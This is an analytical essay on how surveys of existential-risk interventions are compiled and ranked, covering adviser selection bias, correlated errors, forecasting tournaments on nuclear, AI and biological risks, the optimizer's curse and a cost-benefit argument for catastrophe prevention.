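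No survey of existential risk interventions appears to have used any of these methods to publish an estimate of its own coverage. The Global Priorities Project noticed overlap in its sessions, but others cannot use this to estimate coverage because the Project did not publish its full list or say who suggested each proposal.

The MIT collection is a better candidate for this kind of estimate. Its team could merge duplicates among the 831 entries and count how many of the 13 documents contain each mitigation. The estimated total would probably be too low, because the documents sometimes draw on one another. If it were still much larger than the number of distinct mitigations in the collection, that would suggest the collection has missed many.

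A new survey could collect the data with little extra work. The compiler would ask each adviser for a list in private, record who named each option, and have two people merge duplicates separately to see how much their decisions matter. The same records help the compiler decide when to stop. The number of options named by only one adviser, divided by the number of advisers, is roughly the number of new options to expect from the next similar adviser. In the example with 120 options and ten advisers, 60 options were named only once, so the next adviser should add about six. Griffin and Hauser put the full cost of an interview in 1991, including the time to analyse it, at $1,000 to $2,000. At that price each new option would cost a few hundred dollars, so the compiler should keep interviewing advisers.

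## Selection bias when a survey relies on a few advisers

Selection bias is the systematic error that arises when a survey's advisers differ from the whole range of people its compiler could have consulted. An adviser is anyone whose suggestions or judgements decide what enters or stays on a list. Surveys of existential risk often rely on a few advisers who know each other, read the same books and get money from the same funders. Extra interviews are worthwhile only if the new advisers might think of something the earlier ones didn't.

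### Bias and chance error

Suppose several advisers score an option from 0 to 10, and its true value is 4. Their scores will differ because of chance errors. For example, one adviser misreads the question, and another has just seen a similar programme fail. Some of these errors are too high and others too low, so they tend to cancel out in an average. Bias is the error that the advisers share. If they all belong to a field that overrates such options by 2 points, their average will settle near 6 however many advisers the compiler asks.

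If individual scores also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the typical error is 2.8 points with one adviser, 2.2 with five and 2.0 with a hundred. With a hundred advisers, the wrong answer would also look precise, because a 95% confidence interval around their average would be about 5.6 to 6.4.

Shared errors can make a larger group less accurate than a smaller one. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, explain that averaging many opinions works if each person is slightly more likely to be right than wrong and judges independently. Suppose 25 advisers vote on whether an option would work. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each adviser's chance to 40%, the majority is right about 15% of the time, and adding more advisers who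 share the misconception lowers that figure further.

The effective number of advisers is the number of independent advisers whose average would be equally accurate. If any two advisers' errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* judgements has a variance 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large as it would have if the errors were independent. Therefore

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

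| Correlation between errors | 5 advisers | 20 advisers | 100 advisers | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

When advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five advisers count as 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them counts as more than 2. The compiler does much better by consulting advisers from other groups. If errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a group but none between groups, twenty advisers, five from each of four groups, count as 6.7. Five advisers from five different groups count as 5, which is more than a hundred from the same group.

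The formula is easy to misuse because *r* is the correlation between advisers' errors, not between their opinions. Ten astronomers who agree that an asteroid will miss the Earth probably agree because they are right. Nobody knows the true value of most options for reducing existential risk, so a compiler can't calculate *r* from the scores alone. The formula is more useful for deciding whom to ask next than for correcting a finished average.

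### How a panel becomes one-sided

Compilers often find new advisers by asking the ones they already have. Suppose a field is evenly split between two schools of thought, and everyone recommends a member of their own school 80% of the time. If the first adviser names the other four, on average 84% of the panel will belong to that adviser's school. If each adviser names only the next one, the share falls to 73%. Taking one name from each person is better than taking four from the first, and asking for a well-informed person who would disagree is better still.

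Advisers also tend to favour their own field. They know its options best, and many chose the field because they already thought it important. Rethink Priorities said its 2023 list of twenty projects was "heavily skewed" towards AI, because its researchers on average believed AI accounts for most existential risk. Eleven of the twenty projects concern AI and five concern biology. One is a crisis-response unit for either hazard, and the other three would support or check research and grant-making. None is specifically about nuclear war, asteroids or food.

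About 80% of the ideas Rethink Priorities considered came from outside the team, which shows that asking outsiders for suggestions doesn't remove a bias in how insiders judge them. The team also asked one or two trusted people in the relevant fields to comment on the best ideas, and the acknowledgements list at least one person as both a source of ideas and a reviewer. If the researchers are right about AI, the skew in the short list is not a mistake. But a funder who disagrees with them would need to see the other 280 or so ideas, and Rethink Priorities says that such a person might choose very different projects.

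Where the advisers come from has a similar effect. Sutherland and his colleagues acknowledged that most of the experts in their solution scan of ecosystem services came from western Europe. Farmers in Bangladesh may well know ways to limit floods that none of those experts had seen. A list of responses to famine could have similar gaps if nobody on the panel had run a rationing scheme or lived under one.

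Even a varied panel can give narrow answers if everyone starts from the same draft. In a solution scan, the headings in the first version influence what the other experts think to add. Early work can shape a whole literature in the same way. Jehn, Engler and colleagues found in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* that most work in the field on food after a catastrophe builds on two papers from 2015. One compared the cost-effectiveness of resilient foods, and the other set out ways to make the food system more resilient. Later researchers had good reason to build on these papers, but a compiler who consults ten of those researchers will get answers that partly reflect the same two sources.

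Shared funding also links advisers. According to Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021), Open Philanthropy had by December 2021 granted over $196 million for potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. AI received about 59% of this money, though some of those grants had nothing to do with existential risk. Open Philanthropy had also given over $14 million to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cremer worked.

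These figures don't show that the money changed anyone's mind, since a funder may choose people who already agree with it. Either way, a compiler who consults five of its grantees introduces a selection bias, because the same organisation chose all five. The same concern applies to the study by Jehn and colleagues, whose lead author also had funding from Open Philanthropy.

Finally, some options have no advocate among the advisers. Cremer and Kemp noticed that Ord's *The Precipice* treats AI as the greatest existential risk but recommends safety research, not a delay or a halt. They also noticed that existential risk researchers readily suggest banning dangerous biological experiments. Rethink Priorities' list fits this pattern. It includes a campaign to stop virus discovery projects, but its nearest equivalent for AI is coordination between companies, which might cover how fast they scale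 up their models.

A halt to AI may have been among the ideas that Rethink Priorities left out as confidential, sensitive or too risky. It may also have seemed hopeless in 2023. But a long list should include unpromising options, and MIRI has since become an organised advocate for this one. Most of the measures in MIRI's catalogue, such as inspecting data centres, could have been described years earlier. Someone compiling a survey can look for such gaps by asking each adviser for the best option that nobody they know is working on.

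### Who writes the literature

Compilers who work from documents also depend on advisers, namely the people who wrote the documents. To describe these writers, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, in July 2024 for the phrases "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk", and found 3,437 documents. They linked documents that cited the same works. A shared reference counted for less if many other documents also cited it, so two papers that both cited a rarely cited report had a stronger link than two that both cited Bostrom.

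Software then sorted the linked documents into clusters. The nine authors read the titles and abstracts and voted to remove irrelevant clusters, such as those in which "existential risk" meant an illness that threatened one person. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters: foundations of the field, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology.

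The field has grown from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, but a small group of people still writes much of it. About 60% of publications come from the United States and Britain. Around three-quarters of the authors are men, according to software that guesses gender from first names, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. Many of the most prolific authors work or used to work at four organisations: ALLFED, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed. Authorship is most concentrated in food security, where a small group wrote most of the papers and about 85% of the authors are men.

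About a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, and asteroids and ecosystem collapse hardly appear. Jehn and colleagues found no document that examined conflict between great powers as a global catastrophic risk.

Researchers do study these subjects. They had worked on nuclear war for decades before anyone used the terms "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", so most of their papers contain neither. The search missed a study that Jehn himself led, on farming seaweed after a nuclear war, for the same reason. Jehn and colleagues also cite an earlier search of the United Nations digital library, in which 69% of mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war, which suggests that diplomats and academics focus on different dangers.

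The catalogue also leaves out most blogs and online forums, where much of the technical work on AI safety appears. Including them would probably raise AI's share above a quarter, so the imbalance may be greater than the study shows.

A database of options that draws on the same literature will have the same gaps. If compilers found one idea in every ten publications, 150 publications a year would yield about four ideas on AI and almost none on asteroids. The omission would be worse for nuclear war, because options such as hotlines, launch notifications and limits on warheads come mainly from arms-control specialists, whose work a search for "existential risk" would mostly miss. Compilers can avoid this by searching for each hazard with the terms its specialists use, and in several languages if they can read them.

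The evidence that the field is narrow comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Kemp co-wrote both this study and *Democratising Risk*, and Lalitha Sundaram, another of this study's nine authors, co-wrote the earlier estimate of the American and British share. The counts are therefore less independent than they look, though they rest on public data that anyone can check.

### Cremer and Kemp's critique

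Cremer and Kemp made the best-known case that the field's narrowness distorts its recommendations. They wrote from inside it, at the research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The most influential approach to existential risk combines three beliefs. One is that technology should let humans become something better (transhumanism), another that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being (total utilitarianism), and the third that effects on the distant future can matter more than effects today (strong longtermism).
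2. Few people hold all three beliefs.
3. Researchers' values affect which futures they call catastrophes and which remedies they consider.
4. Researchers who take this approach also tend to assume that nobody can stop the development of a technology, so they neglect bans and moratoria.
5. Measures against extreme risks can do great harm themselves.
6. Diverse groups judge better than uniform ones, and people who bear a risk should help decide whether to take it.
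7. The field should therefore recruit more widely and put its policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

The claim about influence was easier to defend for the early years than it is now. In 2021 two of Bostrom's papers had more than 1,000 citations between them, while one of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24. But Cremer and Kemp describe an ideal type and admit that many authors accept only parts of it. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) divides the field into three waves, associating the first with transhumanism and the second with longtermism. The third grew out of contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and focuses less on ethics. Beard and Torres add that individual researchers often move between the waves, so a compiler can't assume that an adviser from an Oxford institute holds all three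 beliefs.

There is good reason to think the beliefs are rare, though there is little direct evidence. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of them men. Neither survey measured public opinion. People don't need unusual values to want to prevent extinction, as Cremer and Kemp accept. For example, 80,000 Hours' estimate of expected deaths counts only people alive at the time.

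The link between advisers' values and the remedies they favour matters most for a list of options. Under Bostrom's definition, a society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Someone who accepts this definition has a reason to leave out any option that might permanently halt progress. The definition makes much less difference to asteroid defence, because an asteroid impact could prevent what almost everyone considers a good future.

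Cremer and Kemp give a counterexample to the claim that nobody can stop a technology. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 treaty then banned the hostile use of such methods. Research on them seems to have dwindled. Someone defending the claim could reply that AI is worth far more to companies and armies than rain-making ever was, so a ban would be harder to keep. That is a good reason to give a ban on AI a low feasibility score, but not to omit it from the survey.

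Cremer and Kemp's warning about harm is also persuasive. Bostrom has discussed a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones so that officials can stop anyone from using a very dangerous technology. He presented this as a response to a hypothetical situation, but Cremer and Kemp point out that he published it in a policy journal with a list of policy implications. They add that a government could use the idea to justify repression. An adviser who has lived under a repressive government would probably notice this risk sooner than one who has not.

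The claim that diverse groups judge better is the least secure. Cremer and Kemp rely partly on a theorem by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson had objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem's assumptions almost guarantee its conclusion, and that it provides no evidence about real groups. The argument from correlated errors is more modest and easier to defend. It is that consulting different advisers helps if they are reasonably competent and make different mistakes.

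Cremer and Kemp note that citizens' assemblies have recommended wide-ranging measures on climate change. An assembly could judge whether people would accept a surveillance programme or a pause in AI development, but it would be a poor way to find a new method of screening DNA. Citizens are therefore more useful for narrowing down and ranking options than for suggesting technical ones. There is still a strong case for asking them early about rationing, evacuation and other measures that depend on public cooperation.

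### Different people, different answers

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to two kinds of adviser. It recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100.

| Cause | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
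|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

The groups disagree about priorities as well as the size of the risk. The experts' median estimate of extinction risk is almost twice as high for engineered pathogens as for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' median is about seven times as high for nuclear war as for engineered pathogens. A compiler who used these estimates to decide how many options to look for under each hazard would produce a different list depending on which group they relied on.

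Recruitment may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who attend such meetings are more likely than most to have heard the arguments for extreme risks and to have found them convincing. The tournament can't separate the effects of expertise from those of belonging to this community.

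The participants debated for months and could win prizes for good arguments as well as for accurate forecasts, but the two groups barely moved closer together on the largest risks. Later events haven't shown which group to trust either, because the institute found little difference in overall accuracy when it checked the questions that had been settled by 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%.

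Surveys about AI depend just as much on the choice of respondents. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts they had picked from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Almost all agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model and allow outside audits. The respondents knew the subject well, but another team would have invited different people. Schuett's team also wrote the 50 statements that respondents judged, so the survey is better evidence about those practices than about any missing from the list.

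Katja Grace and colleagues instead chose respondents by a rule. For a survey published in 2018, they contacted everyone who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 answered. Beard and colleagues single this survey out as an exception among existential-risk surveys, many of which were designed with little concern for participants' diversity or statistical rigour. A rule lets others check who was eligible and who declined. But most of these researchers had no particular knowledge of regulation, so a survey on AI governance would need a different rule, such as inviting everyone who had testified to a parliament about AI.

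This field relies unusually heavily on opinion because it has so little data. Beard and colleagues reviewed estimates of existential risk and found that 45% of the 66 sources relied at least partly on subjective judgement, including every source on AI. They also observed that the media and policymakers often prefer a famous person's estimate to a collective one.

### The case for a few advisers

Good advisers are scarce, and a few of them may be better than a crowd of outsiders. Suppose a specialist's score is typically wrong by 1 point and an outsider's by 3. The average of nine independent outsiders' scores would be as accurate as the specialist's. But if the outsiders' errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging any number of their scores is no more accurate than averaging five independent ones, so they can't match the specialist.

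Specialists also know things that nobody has written down. Someone who has run a DNA screening programme knows which customers are hard to check and which rules suppliers quietly ignore, and a survey of a thousand biologists might not reveal either. A long conversation with the right specialist can also produce options that a questionnaire would miss, because the compiler can ask why an obvious measure has never worked.

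Some people will speak openly only to a compiler they trust. Officials can't criticise their own government's plans in front of forty strangers, and employees of AI companies may have signed confidentiality agreements. Olvera's database of AI policies depended on such trust. Consulting widely about biological weapons could itself be dangerous. Rethink Priorities warned that even publicising how cheap these weapons are becoming could do harm, and recommended that only a few well-placed people pursue its most sensitive projects.

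Finally, a small panel takes little time and work, and a rough list is more useful than a balanced one that comes too late to inform a decision. Rethink Priorities considered about 300 ideas in roughly 100 hours. A consultation on three continents would have taken months, and some of the AI ideas could have been out of date by the end.

These are good reasons to consult few people, but most of them don't require the people to be alike. Interviewing five specialists from different professions, countries and funders takes about as much work as interviewing five colleagues. Trust is the main exception, because friends usually trust a compiler more than strangers do. A trusted go-between can help, such as a former official who interviews serving officials and passes on their ideas without their names.

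### Testing the remedies

A compiler can recruit by stratum, dividing possible advisers into groups and recruiting from each. This directly counteracts the bias from referrals and shared funding. But four hazards, three professions and three regions give 36 combinations, which is too many for a small survey. The compiler of a small survey can instead make sure that every hazard, profession and region appears at least once, which may take only four people. Four advisers chosen this way are likely to share fewer errors than four from one institute, although one person can't represent all lawyers or all of Asia.

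The compiler also has to choose the strata and may overlook the division that matters most. For AI, grouping people by their views on whether to halt development would probably add more variety than grouping them by age. Stratification can also lower the quality of the panel if the compiler fills a gap with someone who knows little about the subject.

**Private answers before discussion.** Good evidence supports asking people to write down their own ideas before they hear anyone else's. In a series of experiments, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe (1987) found that people working alone produced more ideas between them than the same number of people brainstorming together, mainly because group members had to wait their turn to speak. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions and showed some of them the others' answers. Those students' estimates became more alike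 without becoming more accurate as a group, and the students grew more confident in them.

Private answers cost almost nothing, but they can't help if everyone has already read the same handbook.

In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their answers. Anonymity stops junior members from deferring to senior ones. Beard and colleagues recommend that researchers on existential risk use this method more widely. Gene Rowe and George Wright (2001) reviewed studies of the method and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of opinions in twelve comparisons, less accurate in two, and about equal in two.

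Most studies of Delphi used questions with known answers, so they don't show that it works for questions about extinction. Lorenz's experiment with students suggests that answers may converge because people conform. In the persuasion tournament, by contrast, people with firm opinions hardly changed them. Delphi is therefore better for finding out why advisers disagree about an option than for getting them to agree. Using it to gather options is risky, because a summary of the group's most popular ideas can leave out a good one that only one person suggested. Beard and colleagues note that some studies got better results by giving outlying opinions more weight, which is another reason to keep them.

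**A second list by an independent team** is the best test for a bias that the first team can't see in itself, provided that the second team has different training and funding and doesn't look at the first list. The comparison is most informative when the compiler breaks it down by type. Suppose the second team names 50 options, and the first team already has 32 of them, or 64%. If those 32 include 27 of the 30 technical options but only 5 of the 20 legal ones, the first team has found 90% of the technical options and 25% of the legal ones, and it should consult lawyers.

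A second team could double the cost, but even a small team that spends a week on its list would probably find a gap of this size. It would not find a gap that both teams share. For example, if neither team includes anyone from Africa, their agreement is not evidence of what people there would have added.

If a compiler records who suggested and scored each option, others can check how much the result depends on one group. Rethink Priorities named many of the people who contributed ideas, which is more than most compilers do, but did not say who contributed each idea. Advisers who need anonymity can appear under a label such as "employee of an AI company".

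Suppose six advisers from one institute give an option 9 out of 10, and four people from elsewhere give it 4. The average is 7, which might put the option near the top of the list. Without the institute's advisers it would score 4, and with the two groups weighted equally it would score 6.5. These scores don't establish which group is right, so the compiler should ask both for their reasons before ranking the option.

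## From a long list to a short list

A compiler with several hundred options can't study them all, so the first cut has to rely on quick judgements, which contain large errors. Some later steps correct these errors, and others only hide them.

### From 300 ideas to 20

Rethink Priorities' 2023 list of twenty projects is a good example to follow because the team described how it chose them and estimated how often its choices would turn out to be wrong. The team wanted candidates for new organisations that it might help launch. It started with about 300 ideas, about 80% of them from outside the team, and spent about 100 hours cutting them to twenty.

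Three researchers first scored the ideas with a weighted factor model, spending about two minutes on each. At that rate, one pass through the list takes about ten hours. In a weighted factor model, assessors score each option on several factors, weight each score by the factor's importance, and add up the results.

Adding the factors can put the wrong option first. Suppose impact counts for 50% of the total, the chance of success for 30% and low cost for 20%. A treaty that would end a danger but hardly any state would sign might score 10, 1 and 5, for a total of 6.3. A modest reform might score 5, 7 and 6, for a total of 5.8. The treaty ranks first, but multiplying impact by the chance of success would give it 10 points and the reform 35. Multiplying is safer when an option is worthless if any one factor is missing.

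Scoring sheets can also leave out harm. Turchin wanted assessors to consider the chances that a plan would itself cause a catastrophe or stop other plans from working. For example, giving up advanced technology would rule out settling space. A factor for harm has to be able to make the total negative, or a dangerous plan can score fairly well because it is cheap and quick.

After the first scoring, one or two trusted specialists looked at the best ideas in their fields and marked any that seemed especially promising or unpromising. This could correct the researchers' ignorance but not a bias that the specialists shared. One researcher then spent about half an hour on each of the top 30 ideas, using the same criteria as before, and a colleague checked the reasoning. The team consulted specialists again about some ideas. Finally, one researcher chose the public list, leaving out sensitive projects,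 and proposed a top five for the others to review.

Rethink Priorities guessed that, after another five to ten hours of work on any given idea, it would drop the idea about 40% of the time, roughly the rate in its previous round in late 2022. At that rate, it would drop about eight of the twenty ideas. If the chances were independent, it would keep all of the top five only 8% of the time. Checking all twenty would take 100 to 200 hours, at least as long as the whole selection had taken.

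The 40% covers only ideas that the team wrongly kept. The team also expected that some ideas it had left out were much better than it had thought, but it didn't estimate how many. It judged the ideas without considering who would carry them out, though it warned that their value depended heavily on this. A founder with the right skills for the fifteenth project may therefore do more good with it than with the first.

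### The optimizer's curse

The idea with the highest score is probably worse than its score suggests, because ideas that the assessors overrated are more likely to come first than ones they underrated. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

Suppose the true values of 300 ideas have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that quick scoring adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2.

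1. The variances add up, so the scores have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24.
2. The highest of 300 such scores is typically about 2.9 standard deviations above the average, which is about 6.4.
3. Differences in true value account for only a fifth of the variance, so on average only a fifth of the top score is real. The winner's expected true value is about 1.3.

The best idea on the list has a true value of about 2.9, so choosing the idea with the top score yields less than half of that. The table compares this approach with two methods that take more care.

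| Method | Expected true value of the winner | Chance that the best idea reaches the top 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One quick score for each idea | 1.3 | About 50% |
| Average of three independent quick scores | 1.9 | Nearly 80% |
| One quick score, then a review of the top 30 with half the error | 2.0 | About 50% |

The review corrects inflated scores, but it can't recover an idea that ranked 31st and was cut. Using more scorers at the start helps with both problems. The review also can't correct errors that it shares with the first round. Rethink Priorities used the same criteria in both rounds, so a mistake in the criteria would have affected both.

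A compiler can also shrink each score towards the average, shrinking less certain scores more. In the example, this means multiplying each score by a fifth. The order can change only if some scores are more uncertain than others. A new idea for regulating AI that scores 4, with an error of 2, shrinks to 0.8. A well-studied telescope that scores 2, with an error of 0.5, shrinks only to 1.6, so it should rank higher.

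Shrinking does penalise new ideas, but a low expected value isn't a reason to forget about one. The AI proposal could be worth far more or far less than 0.8, so it may deserve a few hours of research before anyone decides whether to fund it.

Two researchers could find out how large the errors are by separately scoring the same 30 ideas, which would take each of them an hour. If their errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the differences between their scores is twice the variance of one researcher's errors.

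### Forecasts of what nuclear policies would achieve

To find how much a policy would lower a risk, forecasters can estimate the chance of the event twice, with and without the policy. A funder can't learn this from a score out of ten or an ordinary forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening can infer little about whether a particular action would change that chance.

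Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) put such questions to 110 experts on nuclear weapons and 41 superforecasters in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. All but three participants completed both of its surveys, and the median participant spent nine hours on them. The study defined a nuclear catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

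Williams and colleagues then asked participants to estimate how six policies would change this chance, counting only effects that the policy itself would cause. For a new arms treaty, for instance, participants were to count any reduction in risk from limiting weapons, but ignore that the treaty would also be a sign that relations had already improved. Participants also estimated how likely each policy was, and how much more likely it would be if a nonprofit had $500 million to promote it. The table gives the medians.

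| Policy | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Same, with $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network for leaders of all nuclear states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| Reviews by every nuclear state of how it might launch by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Limits on risky AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% | 20% | 30% |
| Ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 10% |
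| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Treaty against making more material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% | 6.5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | Not asked | Not asked |

Williams and colleagues found that the six policies together would halve the risk, but considered it very unlikely that governments would adopt them all. If each adoption were independent of the others, the chance of all six would be about one in 700,000 by the experts' estimates. The real chance must be higher, since a government willing to adopt one policy is more likely to adopt another, but the 50% reduction is still a poor guide to what a funder could achieve.

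The last two columns are more useful for that. By the experts' medians, $500 million would make the crisis network 10 percentage points more likely, and the network would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.85 percentage points. Multiplying these gives a reduction of 0.085 points, or 8,500 fewer expected deaths if a catastrophe kills 10 million people, at about $59,000 per death averted. The superforecasters' medians give 800 fewer deaths, at $625,000 each. Multiplying medians is a rough method, but the tenfold gap shows that the two groups disagree about how much good the money would do, even though they agree on which two policies would lower the risk most.

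Respondents also disagreed about whether ending the president's sole authority would lower or raise the risk. Eight per cent of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters thought it would raise the risk, because it could delay a response in a crisis and make deterrence less credible. Estimates of the size of an effect also varied widely. The middle half of the experts expected the crisis network to cut the risk by anywhere from 10% to 51%.

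Before collecting these forecasts, Williams and colleagues chose the policies from interviews, the first survey and proposals by organisations that work on nuclear issues, partly according to how practical each policy was and how likely governments were to adopt it. They acknowledge that their choice may not represent the full range of views, and that very few participants came from East Asia, eastern Europe or the Middle East. Experts with more years in the field tended to expect less from the policies.

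Nobody can check most of the forecasts soon. Even in 2045, one outcome will be weak evidence about whether 5% or 1% was the better estimate. Participants therefore also predicted what the median expert would answer, as an early test of their skill. Someone who does well understands opinion in the field, but the test can't detect a mistake the whole field makes.

Others have tried similar methods for AI. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute brought together forecasters and specialists to find the policies that would most reduce the existential risk from AI with unintended goals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project in which Metaculus forecasters estimate whether measures to build trust between nuclear powers would work.

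### Forecasts about AI and biology

Some biological forecasts can already be compared with a result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

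The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their most capable models closed and protected them against jailbreaks (tricks to get around a model's refusals), and if the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

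The same experts greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Most thought no model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. The median expert had said this ability would raise the annual risk to 1.5%, so by that estimate the risk was already five times the baseline.

A later comparison suggests a weaker link between the test and the danger. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of Active Site's randomised trial, in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus.

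| Share of novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI thus did well on a test sooner than forecasters expected, but it helped beginners in a laboratory less than they expected. If models give attackers less help, safeguards on models can remove less risk. This matters less for DNA screening, which also stops attackers who don't use AI.

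When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate for a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them what they would estimate if a new trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, and the median rose to 0.7%. Since the original trial used models from mid-2025, repeating it with current ones would be a good use of money, and the result could change the ranking of several options at once.

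### A cost-benefit case for a package

A cost-benefit analysis also depends on an estimate of what the measures would achieve. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the United States should fund a large package against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if it ignores future generations. The package includes prototype vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and argue as follows:

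1. The package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. It would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, an American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package would therefore save at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans, on average.
4. The Department of Transportation values each life saved at $7 million or more, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. The lives are worth at least $1.27 trillion.
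5. If the benefits come only after ten years, and the government discounts them at 7% a year, they are worth $646 billion today.
6. This is more than the cost, so the government should fund the package.

Most of these inputs are cautious. The department's main figure for the value of a life was $11.8 million in 2021, and agencies often use a discount rate of 3%. Changing one input at a time shows which matter most.

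| Input changed | Benefit | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| Life worth $11.8 million | $1.09 trillion | 2.7 |
| Discount rate of 3% | $945 billion | 2.4 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion | 8.1 |
| Risk falls by 0.05 points | $323 billion | 0.8 |
| Risk falls by 0.01 points | $65 billion | 0.2 |

The conclusion depends mainly on the estimated reduction in risk. With the other inputs unchanged, the package breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate than 0.1, but they don't derive either figure from the individual measures. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They admit that a full defence would take more space than they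 have.

Whether the claim is plausible depends on the size of the risk. Using Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics and his 5% estimate for full-scale nuclear war, they calculate a 17% risk of global catastrophe over a century, or about 1.85% in a decade. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove only about a twentieth of that risk. But someone who puts the risk at 0.1% a decade would have to believe that the package removes more than 60% of it for the spending to break even.

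A single total also doesn't show which measures are worth their cost. Of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion goes to biology, and up to $10 billion each goes to AI and nuclear weapons. If AI research provided 0.08 of the 0.1 points, the other measures would cost far more than their benefits are worth, but the package as a whole would still pass a cost-benefit test.

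Their separate argument about pandemics removes most of this objection. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance of happening each year, cutting the chance to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological measures cost. The remaining $20 billion, for measures on AI and nuclear weapons, would then have to lower the risk of global catastrophe by only about 0.003 percentage points. The case for the package is therefore stronger when the two parts are defended separately, provided that the biological measures would prevent a fifth of such pandemics.

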